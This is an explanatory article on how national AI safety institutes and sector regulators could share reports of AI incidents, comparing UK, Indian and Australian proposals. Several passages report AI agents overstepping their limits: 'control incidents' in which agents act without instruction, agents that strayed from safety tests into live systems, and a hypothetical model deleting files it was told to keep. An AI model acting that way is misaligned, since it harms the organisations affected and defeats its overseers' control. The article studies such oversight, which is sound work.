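# Secure reporting of AI incidents and risks between a national AI safety institute and sector regulators

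## What the institute and the regulators each know

Secure reporting between an AI safety institute and sector regulators is the exchange of sensitive information, within one country's government, about AI systems that have caused or could cause harm. An AI safety institute is a national public body that tests advanced AI models and advises government on the results. A sector regulator is a public authority with legal powers over one industry, such as banking, medicines, energy or telecoms. The institute learns how a model behaves in tests, often before the public can use it, while the regulators learn what happens once banks, hospitals and network operators are using it. A reporting channel is the set of rules, people and technical systems they use to share this knowledge.

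*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a group in Beijing for the World Internet Conference, reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Two kinds of public body

The United Kingdom set up the first AI safety institute in November 2023. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave it the job of examining and testing new types of AI, so that a better understanding of them could inform regulation. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is a research organisation inside the science and technology department, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, checking, for instance, how much a model can help with a cyberattack, how well its safeguards stop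 misuse, and whether people can keep control of a model that acts on its own. It also briefs policymakers, for example in a recent letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham dated 29 November (AI Security Institute, 2026).

AI safety institutes usually cannot order a company to do anything. A few months after the British institute launched, the trade association techUK (2024) described it as an evaluator and not a regulator. Its staff treat test results as early warnings and do not certify any model as safe. They publish only selected results and keep the details of their methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar organisations in ten other countries and note that the British one relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models.

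One exception to this pattern is in the European Union's AI Act, which allows the European Commission itself to intervene after a serious incident with one of the most powerful general-purpose models. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) stresses that the Act leaves this to the Commission's discretion.

A sector regulator, by contrast, deals directly with firms and can make them answer its questions. The Bank of England authorises banks, supervises them, collects regulatory reports from them and can take enforcement action. It also hosts a forum for sharing information about frontier AI, where its *Frontier AI* article on "harness engineering" explains how to build the software around a model so that defenders can use the model safely against cyberattacks.

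Many industries had incident reporting long before AI became a concern. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists several American schemes, including the road safety regulator's portal for reporting defects. A driver-assistance failure can therefore reach a public authority today, but the report may not mention AI, because the person filling in the form may have noticed only that the car braked too late.

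Regulators tend to lack knowledge of the models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how successive British governments told existing regulators to govern AI at the point of use, rather than regulate the underlying technology. Four of those regulators, covering communications, competition, personal data and financial conduct, formed a joint forum in 2020 to share practice and avoid duplication. But in 2022 the Alan Turing Institute found that the regulators had too little AI expertise, poor coordination and tight resources.

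### Incidents, near misses and warnings

In a hypothetical case, a company (the developer) trains a general-purpose language model, and a hospital (the deployer) uses it in a tool that summarises patients' notes. The tool leaves a penicillin allergy out of a summary, a doctor prescribes penicillin, and the patient falls ill. This is an AI incident, an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. If a nurse had spotted the omission in time, it would have been a near miss, an event that could easily have caused an incident but did not. A risk report is a warning given before any incident. For example, the institute's testers might notice that the model's newest version drops details from long documents, and tell the health regulator before any patient is harmed.

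The definition of an incident follows one proposed by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. Its explainer *Name it to tame it* lists the harms that count: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that "could plausibly lead to" one of these harms an AI hazard.

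Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the definitions of "incident" in use and found that they differ most in how they treat harm that has not yet happened. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, accepts "near harm" events as incidents. The EU's legal category of "serious incident" covers only harm that has occurred. The nurse's catch would therefore count as an incident in the database but not as a serious incident under EU law, so the two counts can't meaningfully be added together.

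Incidents also differ in the part the AI played. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST, separates attacks on an AI system, such as stealing a model or poisoning its data, from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, adds the "control incident", in which an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. If a bank's agent made payments without authority, that would be a control incident even if no outsider lost money. If a criminal had slipped the agent a hidden instruction to pay, the same payments would count as instructed, and the guidance would not treat them as primarily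 a control incident. The bank may well not know at first which of the two has happened.

### What travels in each direction

*Keep Australians safe*, part of the Australian Government's national AI plan, distinguishes "upstream" risks, which lie in what a model can do and how its developer built it, from "downstream" harms, which people experience when someone uses the system. Australia's AI Safety Institute tests models, monitors harms across the economy and undertakes to give regulators technical information. Regulators keep responsibility for harms in their own fields and commit to reporting gaps in the law to the institute. Routinely sending it individual incident reports would go well beyond that commitment.

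Such a flow matters because developers and institutes can test only for failures they have thought of, and automated monitoring after release does not catch all the others. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study by Yan and colleagues of generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. Signs of trouble are also scattered among developers, cloud providers, the firms that build products on a model, and those firms' customers, so no single organisation sees all of them.

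Sidhu and colleagues also compared the reporting forms that the European Commission, the OECD and a Georgetown University research centre have drawn up. From their comparison, a useful message from a regulator to the institute would contain:

- the dates on which the failure began, ended and came to light, with a note of which are estimates;
- the product and its version, and the model and model version underneath it;
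- the setting, including how far the system acted on its own and whether other AI systems took part;
- what went wrong and the likely cause, as far as anyone knows;
- the kind of harm, how severe it was, and whom it affected.

A regulator should also report the volume of use, because ten bad summaries in a thousand are a different problem from ten in a million. Where the law allows, the inputs and logs from the event are more useful than any description, because the institute's staff can use them to try to reproduce the failure on the model. A regulator can't provide all of this at once, so the Commission's form requires little information about causes at the start and leaves the root cause to a final report.

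The institute sends regulators warnings, test findings and technical help. The AI Security Institute has published one finding of this kind. It measured the hacking skills of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that two recent ones performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. This finding did not come from an incident, but a banking supervisor can still use it. If a closed model can find flaws in payment software today, criminals may be able to run a similar tool on their own machines in about half a year, without the original developer's safeguards.

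The supervisor would still want to know more than a published summary can hold. A good warning identifies the exact model version, the behaviour, how often it appeared, and the test conditions, above all whether the safeguards were on and which tools the model had. It also states how confident the testers are, what deployers can do in the meantime, and how widely the regulator may share the warning. Only the regulator, not the institute, can find out which firms use the model and what they use it for.

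### Why one regulator's count is not enough

Many industries now build on the same few models, so one fault can affect several industries at once. At the end of August 2026 Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments created to monitor cross-border risks, called on financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". Martin (2026) noted in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that the warning followed evaluations in which advanced models had acted without authority against outside systems. A fault can also go unnoticed if it causes only small failures in each industry, none serious enough to worry any one regulator.

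Suppose that hospitals, banks and energy companies all use the model that drops details from long documents, and that each sector's regulator expects one such failure a month. If each regulator sees three this month, should anyone be alarmed?

The Poisson distribution is the usual tool for counts of rare events. It applies when events happen independently at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the chance of exactly k events is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. If a sector averages one failure a month, the chance of none in a month is about 37%, of one also 37%, and of two 18%. These add up to 92%, leaving about 8% for three or more. A sector will therefore have a month like this one by luck about once a year, so a sensible regulator will note it and wait.

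But the three counts combined have an expected total of three failures and an actual total of nine. The same formula, with an average of three, gives a chance of about 0.4% for nine or more failures, so luck alone would produce such a month about once in twenty-two years.

A regulator working alone could insist on equally strong evidence, but it would take longer to get it, because it would have to wait for a month with at least five failures. If the fault had tripled the failure rate, any one regulator would see that many in only about 18% of months, whereas the pooled count would reach nine in about 54%.

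The calculation rests on three assumptions, and real reports will strain all of them.

The events have to be independent. A newspaper story about missing allergies will prompt other hospitals to check their files, and a cluster of reports may then reflect the story more than the model. It is also unclear whether one failure repeated across many deployments of a model counts as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

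The expected number of failures has to be known. If use of the model had doubled unnoticed, each sector should have expected two failures, and nine in total would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

Every report has to identify the underlying model, which may be the hardest condition to meet. The European Commission's form mainly identifies the product, by its database number, serial or batch number, and software version. If one model runs both a hospital's note-taker and a bank's document reader, nobody could tell that from comparing the two reports. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) also found that nobody has yet worked out in practice, at sector level, what counts as a serious incident caused by a general-purpose model.

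Pooling can also hide a cluster of failures in one sector, so somebody has to look at both the total and the separate counts. If the energy regulator saw five failures and the other two saw one each, a total of seven or more would have about a 3% probability of arising by chance, compared with about 0.4% for five or more in energy alone.

### Who should receive the report first?

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists who receives reports as one of seven features that define a reporting system, and draws on nine safety-critical industries to compare agencies that regulate with agencies that do not. For AI, there are five main options for who receives reports.

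- The sector regulator should receive the report, because it already has powers over the firm and the firm already knows the route.
- One central body should receive reports from every sector, so that somebody is in a position to add up the counts.
- The law should settle the matter, by obliging developers or deployers to report defined events to a named authority within a deadline.
- A confidential body with no part in enforcement should receive the report, much as NASA collects aviation safety reports on behalf of the American aviation regulator.
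- Security agencies should receive the report first, at least when an AI agent has broken out of its operator's limits or when the details would help an attacker.

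## The case for leaving reports with sector regulators

Leaving reports with sector regulators would require the least change. In India, for example, telecoms operators must already report security incidents within six hours under the government's 2024 rules, so they have staff who write these reports and a public authority to send them to. When an AI system on the network fails, the operator could report it the same way, and the authority could pass on whatever the AI safety institute needs to know.

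A regulator can typically also act on a report by demanding records, fining the operator or ordering it to fix the fault, whereas most AI safety institutes can only make requests. An operator also has to deal with its regulator for years, so hiding a failure could damage a relationship on which its licence may depend.

Knowledge of the industry matters most when nothing has obviously broken. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2026) uses an example from the O-RAN Alliance, an industry group. A mobile mast can use AI to aim its signal at the people using it, a technique called beamforming. Suppose the operator trains the model on data from users along one diagonal path, then tests it on more data from the same path. The model passes but then gives worse service to everybody who lives off the diagonal, even though nobody has attacked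 the network and no service is down. A telecoms engineer who sees many complaints from one side of a district might suspect the cause, but a specialist in language models probably wouldn't.

Another argument is that a general collection may overlook industries whose incidents get little attention. Agarwal and Nene (2026) point out in *A Federated Architecture for Sector-Led AI Governance* that incidents from social media and self-driving cars dominate the existing AI incident databases, while telecoms and energy hardly appear. A regulator devoted to one industry would at least look for that industry's failures. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the databases rely on volunteers and press reports, and journalists seldom write about technical subjects such as beamforming. A central body that could require operators to report might not miss the same incidents.

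### India's federated design

India has no general AI law and leaves AI mostly to its existing regulators, which makes it the best-developed example of this approach. Avinash Agarwal, of India's Department of Telecommunications, and Manisha Nene, of a defence ministry institute, designed a scheme for India by adapting one they had published a year earlier. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) illustrates the earlier scheme with fairness: a law requires AI systems to be fair, a standard defines fairness, a procedure sets out how to test for it, a software tool runs the test, and a certificate records the result. The Indian version assigns each layer to particular bodies.

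| Layer | Who is responsible | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laws and policies | AI Governance Group, ministries, sector regulators, Technical Secretariat | The group sets national policy and coordinates ministries. Regulators make binding rules under existing Acts and handle complaints. The secretariat supports the group. |
| 2. Standards | Bureau of Indian Standards, Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) | Common definitions, categories and technical requirements |
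| 3. Assessment procedures | Standards bodies, AI Safety Institute, academics, industry | Methods for auditing a system or verifying an incident |
| 4. Tools and metrics | Academics and start-ups, with government funding | Software for carrying out the assessments |
| 5. Voluntary compliance | Firms, independent assessors, certification bodies | Self-declarations, disclosures and certificates |

The ministries and regulators in the top layer have the power to compel firms. India's AI Safety Institute supports the central group and helps write procedures, but it has no authority over regulators or firms.

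Agarwal and Nene use the same layers to build a working system for incidents. For example, an operator's beamforming model might have been giving poor service to the villages on one side of a district.

The Department of Telecommunications would first have to make such a failure reportable, which Agarwal and Nene believe it could do under the Telecommunications Act of 2023. The department would grade incidents by risk, require licensed operators to report the high-risk ones and invite voluntary reports of the rest. Each regulator would grade incidents for its own industry, so a fault rated minor in a call centre could be rated serious in a hospital.

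The operator would then fill in a report in a national format that every sector shares. TEC, the telecoms department's standards body, is writing that format. Staff would check the report, look for the root cause and remove identifying details, following procedures also shared by all sectors.

The record would stay in a telecoms database run by either TEC or the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India. The Reserve Bank of India could run the equivalent for finance, and the AI Safety Institute could keep a general database not tied to any single sector. A central body would collect anonymised records from all these databases and search them for patterns. Agarwal and Nene suggest the institute for this role too. The findings would go to the AI Governance Group, which can change policy, and to developers and deployers, who can fix their systems.

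This is a federated database, in which each authority keeps its own records and common rules make it possible to study them together. The regulators collect the reports, TEC sets the format, and the institute analyses them across sectors. If the villages' problem came from a technique that power companies also use to balance their grids, the institute would be the body in a position to notice the shared cause.

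Leaving reports with sector regulators depends on a shared format, or common schema. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) found that existing databases differ so much in structure and detail that they are difficult to combine. The regulators have to agree on field names and on what the entries mean, such as how much harm makes an incident "severe".

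An international standard still in development, ISO/IEC 25870, may make this easier. It provides a framework for reporting AI incidents, including descriptions of the AI system and the harm. NIST presents it as a complement to the forms regulators already use, and its drafters have compared it with American and European reporting schemes for medical devices, among others. A health regulator could then keep its own form and add the AI fields to it, so hospitals would not have to file a second report.

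Regulators could undo much of this by anonymising records carelessly. A record has to hide the operator but name the model and its version, even though the model's developer may also prefer to stay unnamed. If regulators remove the model's details along with the operator's name, the institute could receive reports of nine failures with a single cause and be unable to connect them. It might also count an incident twice if two regulators had each recorded it.

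Agarwal and Nene's incident system exists only on paper. They describe it as a case study that validates the design, but no operator filed a report and no regulator shared one. It shows that the jobs can be divided among bodies that exist or that the government has planned, but not whether the Reserve Bank would hand over its records or how long that would take. Agarwal's department would also gain a larger role under the plan, though he and Nene describe the views in their telecoms paper as personal.

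### An ombudsman in charge

A rival Indian proposal also uses the word "federated" but divides power quite differently. In *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India*, a discussion paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, Raju and Ravindran (2025) propose putting the national database under an independent ombudsman. Their reason is that India has no agency for AI incidents comparable to CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, which handles cyberattacks.

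Reports would reach the ombudsman's staff by several routes:

- Developers, deployers and providers of high-risk AI systems would have to report incidents.
- Organisations with lower-risk systems could report voluntarily.
- Members of the public, journalists and civil society groups could report through a website or a messaging service such as WhatsApp, in regional languages.
- A closed community would bring in reports from whistleblowers, AI developers and open-source contributors.
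- Software would gather further cases from news articles, court filings and existing databases.

Raju and Ravindran propose opening the human routes in stages, starting with the closed community. The mandatory route can't start yet because India has no official classification that companies could use to determine whether their systems are high-risk.

An analyst checks each report and grades its severity from negligible to catastrophic. For physical harm, 1 to 99 deaths would count as severe and 100 or more as catastrophic. An editor removes the names of the reporter and the responsible company, and a manager approves the entry. The ombudsman's staff then send a summary to the company and the sector regulator. The company has to publish a notice and explain to the ombudsman and the regulator what it has done. The regulator works out who is liable, and can impose a fine or have the system taken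 out of service.

In this design the regulator learns of the incident from the ombudsman, after someone else has checked and graded it. In Agarwal and Nene's design the regulator decides what firms must report, keeps the full record and gives the centre an anonymised copy. If a lending model began to reject sound applicants, a bank supervisor might want to call the bank that afternoon rather than wait for an analyst elsewhere to finish an assessment.

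The ombudsman's power could also grow. Experts told Raju and Ravindran that the database should only collect incidents at first, and Raju and Ravindran foresee a gradual move to monitoring and then to regulating. They suggest that an advisory committee might have authority over drastic measures, including shutting down critical services. A sector regulator would have good reason to object, because it is accountable for what happens when those services stop.

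Raju and Ravindran also leave it unclear who the ombudsman would be. They ask for an independent body, but elsewhere name India's AI Safety Institute as an example of a body that could govern the system. An institute that advises the government and helps write test procedures would not be independent in the way an ombudsman usually is.

Their proposal does have the advantage of letting the public report. The villagers with the poor signal would notice the problem long before the operator did, and might not know which authority regulates mobile masts. But public reporting doesn't require an ombudsman. In their telecoms paper, Agarwal and Nene propose letting customers report to the regulator's database as well.

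### What India had adopted by late 2026

By late 2026 India had adopted the policy of relying on sector regulators, but not the reporting system that Agarwal and Nene designed around it. The IT ministry's India AI Governance Guidelines, issued in November 2025, rest largely on existing laws and regulators and do not call for a new law covering all of AI, according to Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026). Agarwal and Nene report that the guidelines cite the five-layer framework and treat incident management as a priority, but in March 2026 they described the practical mechanisms for a federated system as undefined.

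Earlier, in January 2025, a subcommittee advising the government had recommended a more central approach, according to Raju and Ravindran. The Technical Secretariat itself would set up, house and run an AI incident database, and would use this record of real problems to guide responses and prevent repeats.

TEC's incident standard has moved slowly. TEC consulted on a draft covering telecoms and critical digital infrastructure in May 2025 and was still finalising it in March 2026. In June 2026, the United Nations telecommunications agency posted a revised Indian draft of a similar standard for broadband cable networks (ITU, 2026). *Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Integrated Broadband Cable Networks* was then under study, with a target date of July 2026. A format for cable networks would be useful, but banks and hospitals would need their own additions before anyone could compare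 their records.

In August 2025, a Reserve Bank committee recommended that banks and other regulated firms set up AI incident reporting, with allowance for disclosure in good faith. The aim is that a bank that reports an incident promptly should have less to fear from its supervisor. The recommendations do not themselves require banks to report anything.

The duties that do bind firms leave out much of what goes wrong with AI. Agarwal and Nene examined three bodies of law and found a similar gap in each:

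- **Cybersecurity.** The CERT-In rules of 2013 would cover an AI failure that took down a whole network, because the service would no longer be available. They do not cover a model that merely provides worse service to some people than to others.
- **Telecoms.** The six-hour duty applies to a "security incident", which the 2024 rules define by its risk to telecom cybersecurity. Separate rules for critical telecoms infrastructure have the same deadline and the same limit.
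- **Personal data.** The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires firms to report a breach of personal data. A model that causes congestion without exposing anybody's data falls outside it.

The operator in the beamforming example would therefore have nothing to report under any of the three. The same goes for most of a dozen other failures that Agarwal and Nene list, such as a maintenance system that overlooks failing hardware or a model that schedules network reboots at the busiest time of day. Some of these could eventually cause an outage and become reportable, but by then the regulator would have lost its chance to act early.

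The government's more recent plans do not obviously close this gap. In September 2026, sources in the IT ministry said that the duty to report cyber incidents already covers AI agents that act beyond their tasks, and that the ministry was tightening the deadline and the required content (Business Standard, *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications*, 2026). A tighter rule would produce faster and fuller reports about agents that break into systems, but none about the villages unless the ministry also widened the definition of an incident.

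India may also abandon the sector-led approach. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported in April that a new central body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, was expected to push for a single legal framework for every company offering AI tools in India, including the developers of large language models. Such a law could give developers somebody to report to, which the present arrangement largely does not do.

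### Australia's lighter version

Australia starts from the same principle but asks much less of its regulators. The regulators have committed to report gaps in the law to its AI Safety Institute, but not incident records.

Leaving reports with sector regulators avoids several of the difficulties in the Indian design. If regulators do not pool their records, they do not need a common schema, and nobody has to decide what an anonymised record may contain or how to protect queries between databases. A regulator can begin by asking the institute for help with a case it is handling.

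The drawback is that the institute learns only what a regulator thinks is worth mentioning. An Australian telecoms regulator that found the beamforming fault might conclude that its law was adequate, make the operator retrain the model and close the case. That would help the villages, but the institute would not learn of the fault and could not warn an energy regulator whose firms had made the same mistake in training. The institute might detect the pattern through its own monitoring of harms across the economy, but it would not have the regulators' case files.

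### Incidents that no sector owns

Some AI incidents begin outside any regulated industry. In October 2026, for example, India's CERT-In warned that AI agents had entered the live systems of Indian organisations. None of the affected organisations had noticed. Every case came to light because the company providing the AI model reviewed its own records and disclosed what it found (Deccan Chronicle, *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs*, 2026). The warning covered both agents that had strayed out of AI companies' safety tests and agents run by criminals (Hindustan Times, *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged*, 2026). Goswamy (2026), in *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India’s Cyberspace*, called it the first cyber incident India had disclosed in which an AI agent rather than a human carried out the attack.

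Requiring each victim to report to its own regulator would have achieved nothing here, because only the model provider knew about the incident. A banking or telecoms supervisor has no obvious authority over a model provider.

Supporters of sector regulators can answer that their design already allows for this. Agarwal and Nene give the AI Safety Institute a database for incidents that cross sectors, and Raju and Ravindran would send cases from an unregulated industry to the relevant government department. Regulators would also still have work to do after such an attack, because the agents got in through old, well-known security weaknesses that a regulator can order the firms it supervises to fix. This is a reasonable argument for giving regulators a large part in the response, but anyone who makes it accepts that somebody else has to receive the first report.

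Other incidents span several sectors. A hiring tool that rejects older applicants may be in use at a bank, a hospital and a phone company, and each of their regulators may see recruitment as outside its remit. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs the company TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models". He would therefore make rules binding where firms use AI, in areas such as credit, insurance, hiring and public services, and leave them voluntary for model developers. His argument supports reporting to sector regulators in credit and insurance, but hiring has no regulator of its own, so one would have to be chosen.

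Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer at AiEnsured, wants an independent regulator for high-risk and frontier AI that could demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay an unsafe release. A bank supervisor can tell a bank to stop using a model, but it usually can't stop the developer from releasing that model to everyone else. This limit matters less when the operator can fix the fault itself, for example by retraining a badly trained beamforming model. A defect in a general-purpose model remains in every other product that uses it until the developer repairs the model.

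### Unequal regulators and faults they cannot diagnose

Some regulators have far more money and staff than others. Agarwal and Nene accept that their design needs mature regulators and standards bodies, and warn that it could worsen coordination in a country without them. An absent regulator also makes the system less useful to the others, because the institute has fewer records to combine.

The earlier example of hospitals, banks and energy companies shows by how much. Each sector expected one failure a month, and a fault that tripled the rate would push the combined count to the alarm level of nine in about 54% of months. If the energy regulator has nobody to collect reports, the other two sectors expect two failures a month between them. Their count has about a 0.45% chance of reaching seven by luck, so seven is the comparable alarm level to nine across all three sectors, which has a 0.4%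 chance. With the tripled rate, their count would reach seven in only about 39% of months. The institute would also know nothing about failures at energy companies, and might mistake the lack of reports for a lack of failures.

The usual reply is to start small. Agarwal and Nene suggest a trial in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where an authority can test rules before making them binding. Raju and Ravindran would begin with one or two uses of AI in a single important sector, such as healthcare or finance. Starting small is a sensible way to learn how to run the system, but it would not provide a view across sectors until a second and third regulator had joined, and the weakest regulators would probably join last.

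The institute also cannot always make up for a weak regulator. India has formally set up an AI Safety Institute, yet Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (October 2026) still called for one. Mangalwedhe also prioritised the ability to test AI systems independently over any further set of principles.

Even a well-funded regulator may be unable to work out why a model failed. Engineers can often trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular line of code, but Agarwal and Nene point out that it may be impossible to establish exactly why a complex AI model made a biased decision. Raju and Ravindran note that a team without access to the model's logs often can't confirm what a user typed or what the system replied, and has to ask the company that deployed the system.

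Here the regulator and the institute need each other, because the regulator can make the company hand over its logs and the institute has people who may be able to reproduce the fault. Under the Indian design, however, the institute mostly receives anonymised records, which are good for counting failures but may lack the details needed to reproduce one. In a serious case, the regulator would have to send the institute a fuller file, if the law allowed it.

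A report can be useful before the regulator understands the fault, but the regulator does have to find out which model the product contained, and the firm may not know. CERT-In's *Advisories* page links to technical guidelines on AI bills of materials, which are inventories of the models, data and other components in an AI product. If regulators required firms to keep such an inventory, the person filling in the report form could copy the model's name and version from it.

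## The case for one central body that collects reports

Sector regulators can only take reports about the industries they regulate, but general-purpose AI models also cause harm outside them. *AI incident reporting*, a 2024 paper by Shaffer Shane for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (a British think tank), cites an AI system that encouraged a Belgian man to end his own life in 2023. If a chatbot sold as a companion did this in Britain, it would be unclear which regulator should be told. The company is not a bank or a phone network, and it may never have claimed to offer medical treatment. The family, a doctor or the company could report the incident to a central body that accepted reports about any AI system.

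A central body would also make better use of scarce experts. Suppose ten regulators each receive six AI cases a year that need a specialist, and each case takes two weeks. Every regulator would have to find a specialist for twelve weeks' work a year. A central body could handle all sixty cases with three specialists, and each would see twenty cases a year, enough to start recognising recurring faults. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* notes that many British regulators are short of expertise, and suggests that the most capable models may need a more centralised approach.

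Combined counts can reveal a shared fault sooner than separate ones, as the example of hospitals, banks and energy companies showed. In a federated system, nobody can combine the counts until every regulator has adopted the same format and agreed to share its data. A central body can have everyone use the same form from the first day.

A central body would also help in an emergency. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warns that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Suppose one agent gets into the systems of a hospital, a bank and a power company on the same evening. The bank's supervisor wants the developer to shut the agent down at once, but the hospital's investigators want the developer to save the agent's logs first, because a shutdown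 might erase them. If the three regulators give the developer different instructions, someone has to decide what the developer should do first, and it helps if that person already has all three reports.

### The 2024 proposal for Britain

Shaffer Shane addressed the paper to the UK's science and technology department and gave incident reporting three purposes. First, reporting would show the government how AI was causing harm in real use, so it could correct its rules. Second, it would help officials coordinate a fast response to major incidents and then investigate the root causes, for the benefit of every sector. Third, it would provide early warnings of larger harms, which the AI Safety Institute and the government's Central AI Risk Function could use in their risk assessments. In this plan, the department builds the system that collects the reports, and the institute mainly uses them.

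The paper's main finding was a gap. Some regulators would receive some reports about AI, but these were unlikely to capture the new kinds of harm that frontier AI could cause. The department had no central, up-to-date picture of four kinds of incident:

- failures in highly capable general-purpose models, such as discrimination or an agent that pursues the wrong goal;
- failures in the government's own AI, which might wrongly stop somebody's benefits or misjudge a student's exam;
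- misuse, for example in disinformation campaigns or the development of biological weapons;
- harm from AI companions, tutors and therapists, which people may trust deeply and tell a great deal about themselves.

Some AI incidents involve a regulated industry. For example, a bank's lending software might use a discriminatory model, and the bank's supervisor could hear about it. But the supervisor would see a lending problem at one bank, and would have no particular reason to ask whether the same model was also screening tenants.

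Shaffer Shane recommended three immediate steps:

- The government should start reporting failures in its own public services, perhaps by extending the standard it already used to publish details of its algorithms.
- It should ask regulators and outside experts where the most worrying gaps were.
- The department should build up its capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database. The database would begin with the most urgent gap and could eventually take in all the reports that UK regulators receive.

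Under this plan, regulators would continue to collect reports in their own industries, so a hospital could still report to the health regulator. The central body would at first receive only reports that nobody else was collecting.

The paper supports its case with more than 10,000 safety incidents in deployed AI systems that news outlets had recorded since 2014. Like other press counts, this figure shows that there would be incidents to collect, but not what share of failures regulators miss. The gap between regulators' reports and frontier harms is better evidence for a central body, and the second recommendation would have tested how wide that gap was.

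### What the UK government has done since

By December 2026 the UK government had announced plans for responding to serious incidents with AI agents and proposed new legal powers, but had not created a general central body to collect AI incident reports.

For a time the government seemed to be heading towards a broader law. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for a handful of AI companies (Parker, 2025, *Great (public) expectations*). The Tony Blair Institute cites media reports that the resulting bill would turn companies' voluntary safety commitments into law and make the AI Safety Institute an arm's-length body, giving it some independence from ministers. In July 2025 the minister Feryal Clark was still promising AI legislation in an answer published on Parallel Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

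The emphasis then changed. In an April answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) page, another minister, Kanishka Narayan, kept to the long-standing policy of regulating the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use. In July he told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

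A series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems revived the subject in the autumn. On 12 October Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government was developing plans for what to do when AI agents cause serious harm. The National Cyber Security Centre, the digital and culture department and the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) were working on them together. The plans come close to the coordinated response that Shaffer Shane had asked for, but they cover only one kind of incident. Narayan did not announce a database, a way for the public to report, or a system for reporting failures in the government's own AI.

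The government was also considering changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill so that organisations could identify and report near misses. The bill protects essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. A week later the government tabled an amendment. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and the details will come in secondary legislation after a consultation with industry.

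Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that if an energy company or data centre uses a model, the clause could bring both the model and its developer under the Bill as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, test its systems, make it run its own tests and penalise it for refusing. These substantial powers would depend on a connection to an essential service, so the maker of a companion chatbot that no hospital or power company used might well fall outside them.

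The tabled clause did not satisfy Parliament's specialists. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten critical gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting.

The institute's legal status has also changed little. The AI Security Institute's website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry, not a separate legal body. Ministers can generally move, merge or shrink a directorate without passing a law, and Narayan's October statement on AI came from a different department, the Cabinet Office. The institute would have to rely on developers' goodwill to get incident reports, as it does for access to models.

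### A dedicated regulator

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group on data and AI, thinks a better flow of information would not be enough. In a report of 13 July 2026, it argued that the AI Security Institute has world-class technical skill but relies on companies' cooperation and has no connection to regulatory action. According to MLex's summary of the argument in *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), this leaves a gap between identifying a risk and preventing it.

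Suppose the institute finds that a new model deletes files it was told to keep. It can tell the developer, who may fix the fault. If the developer considers the fault minor and releases the model anyway, the institute can warn sector regulators. But they can restrict only the firms they supervise, and most of the model's users may be elsewhere. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ.

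The institute faces the same obstacle when it receives an incident report. Suppose a hospital reports that the model has deleted patients' files, and the health regulator passes the report to the institute. The institute can reproduce the fault and learn exactly what is wrong, but it can't make anyone repair it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes a dedicated regulator for AI developers, with powers to compel access to models for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when harms come to light. The regulator could intervene only if it heard about harms, so it would need either its own reporting channel or a reliable supply of reports from other regulators.

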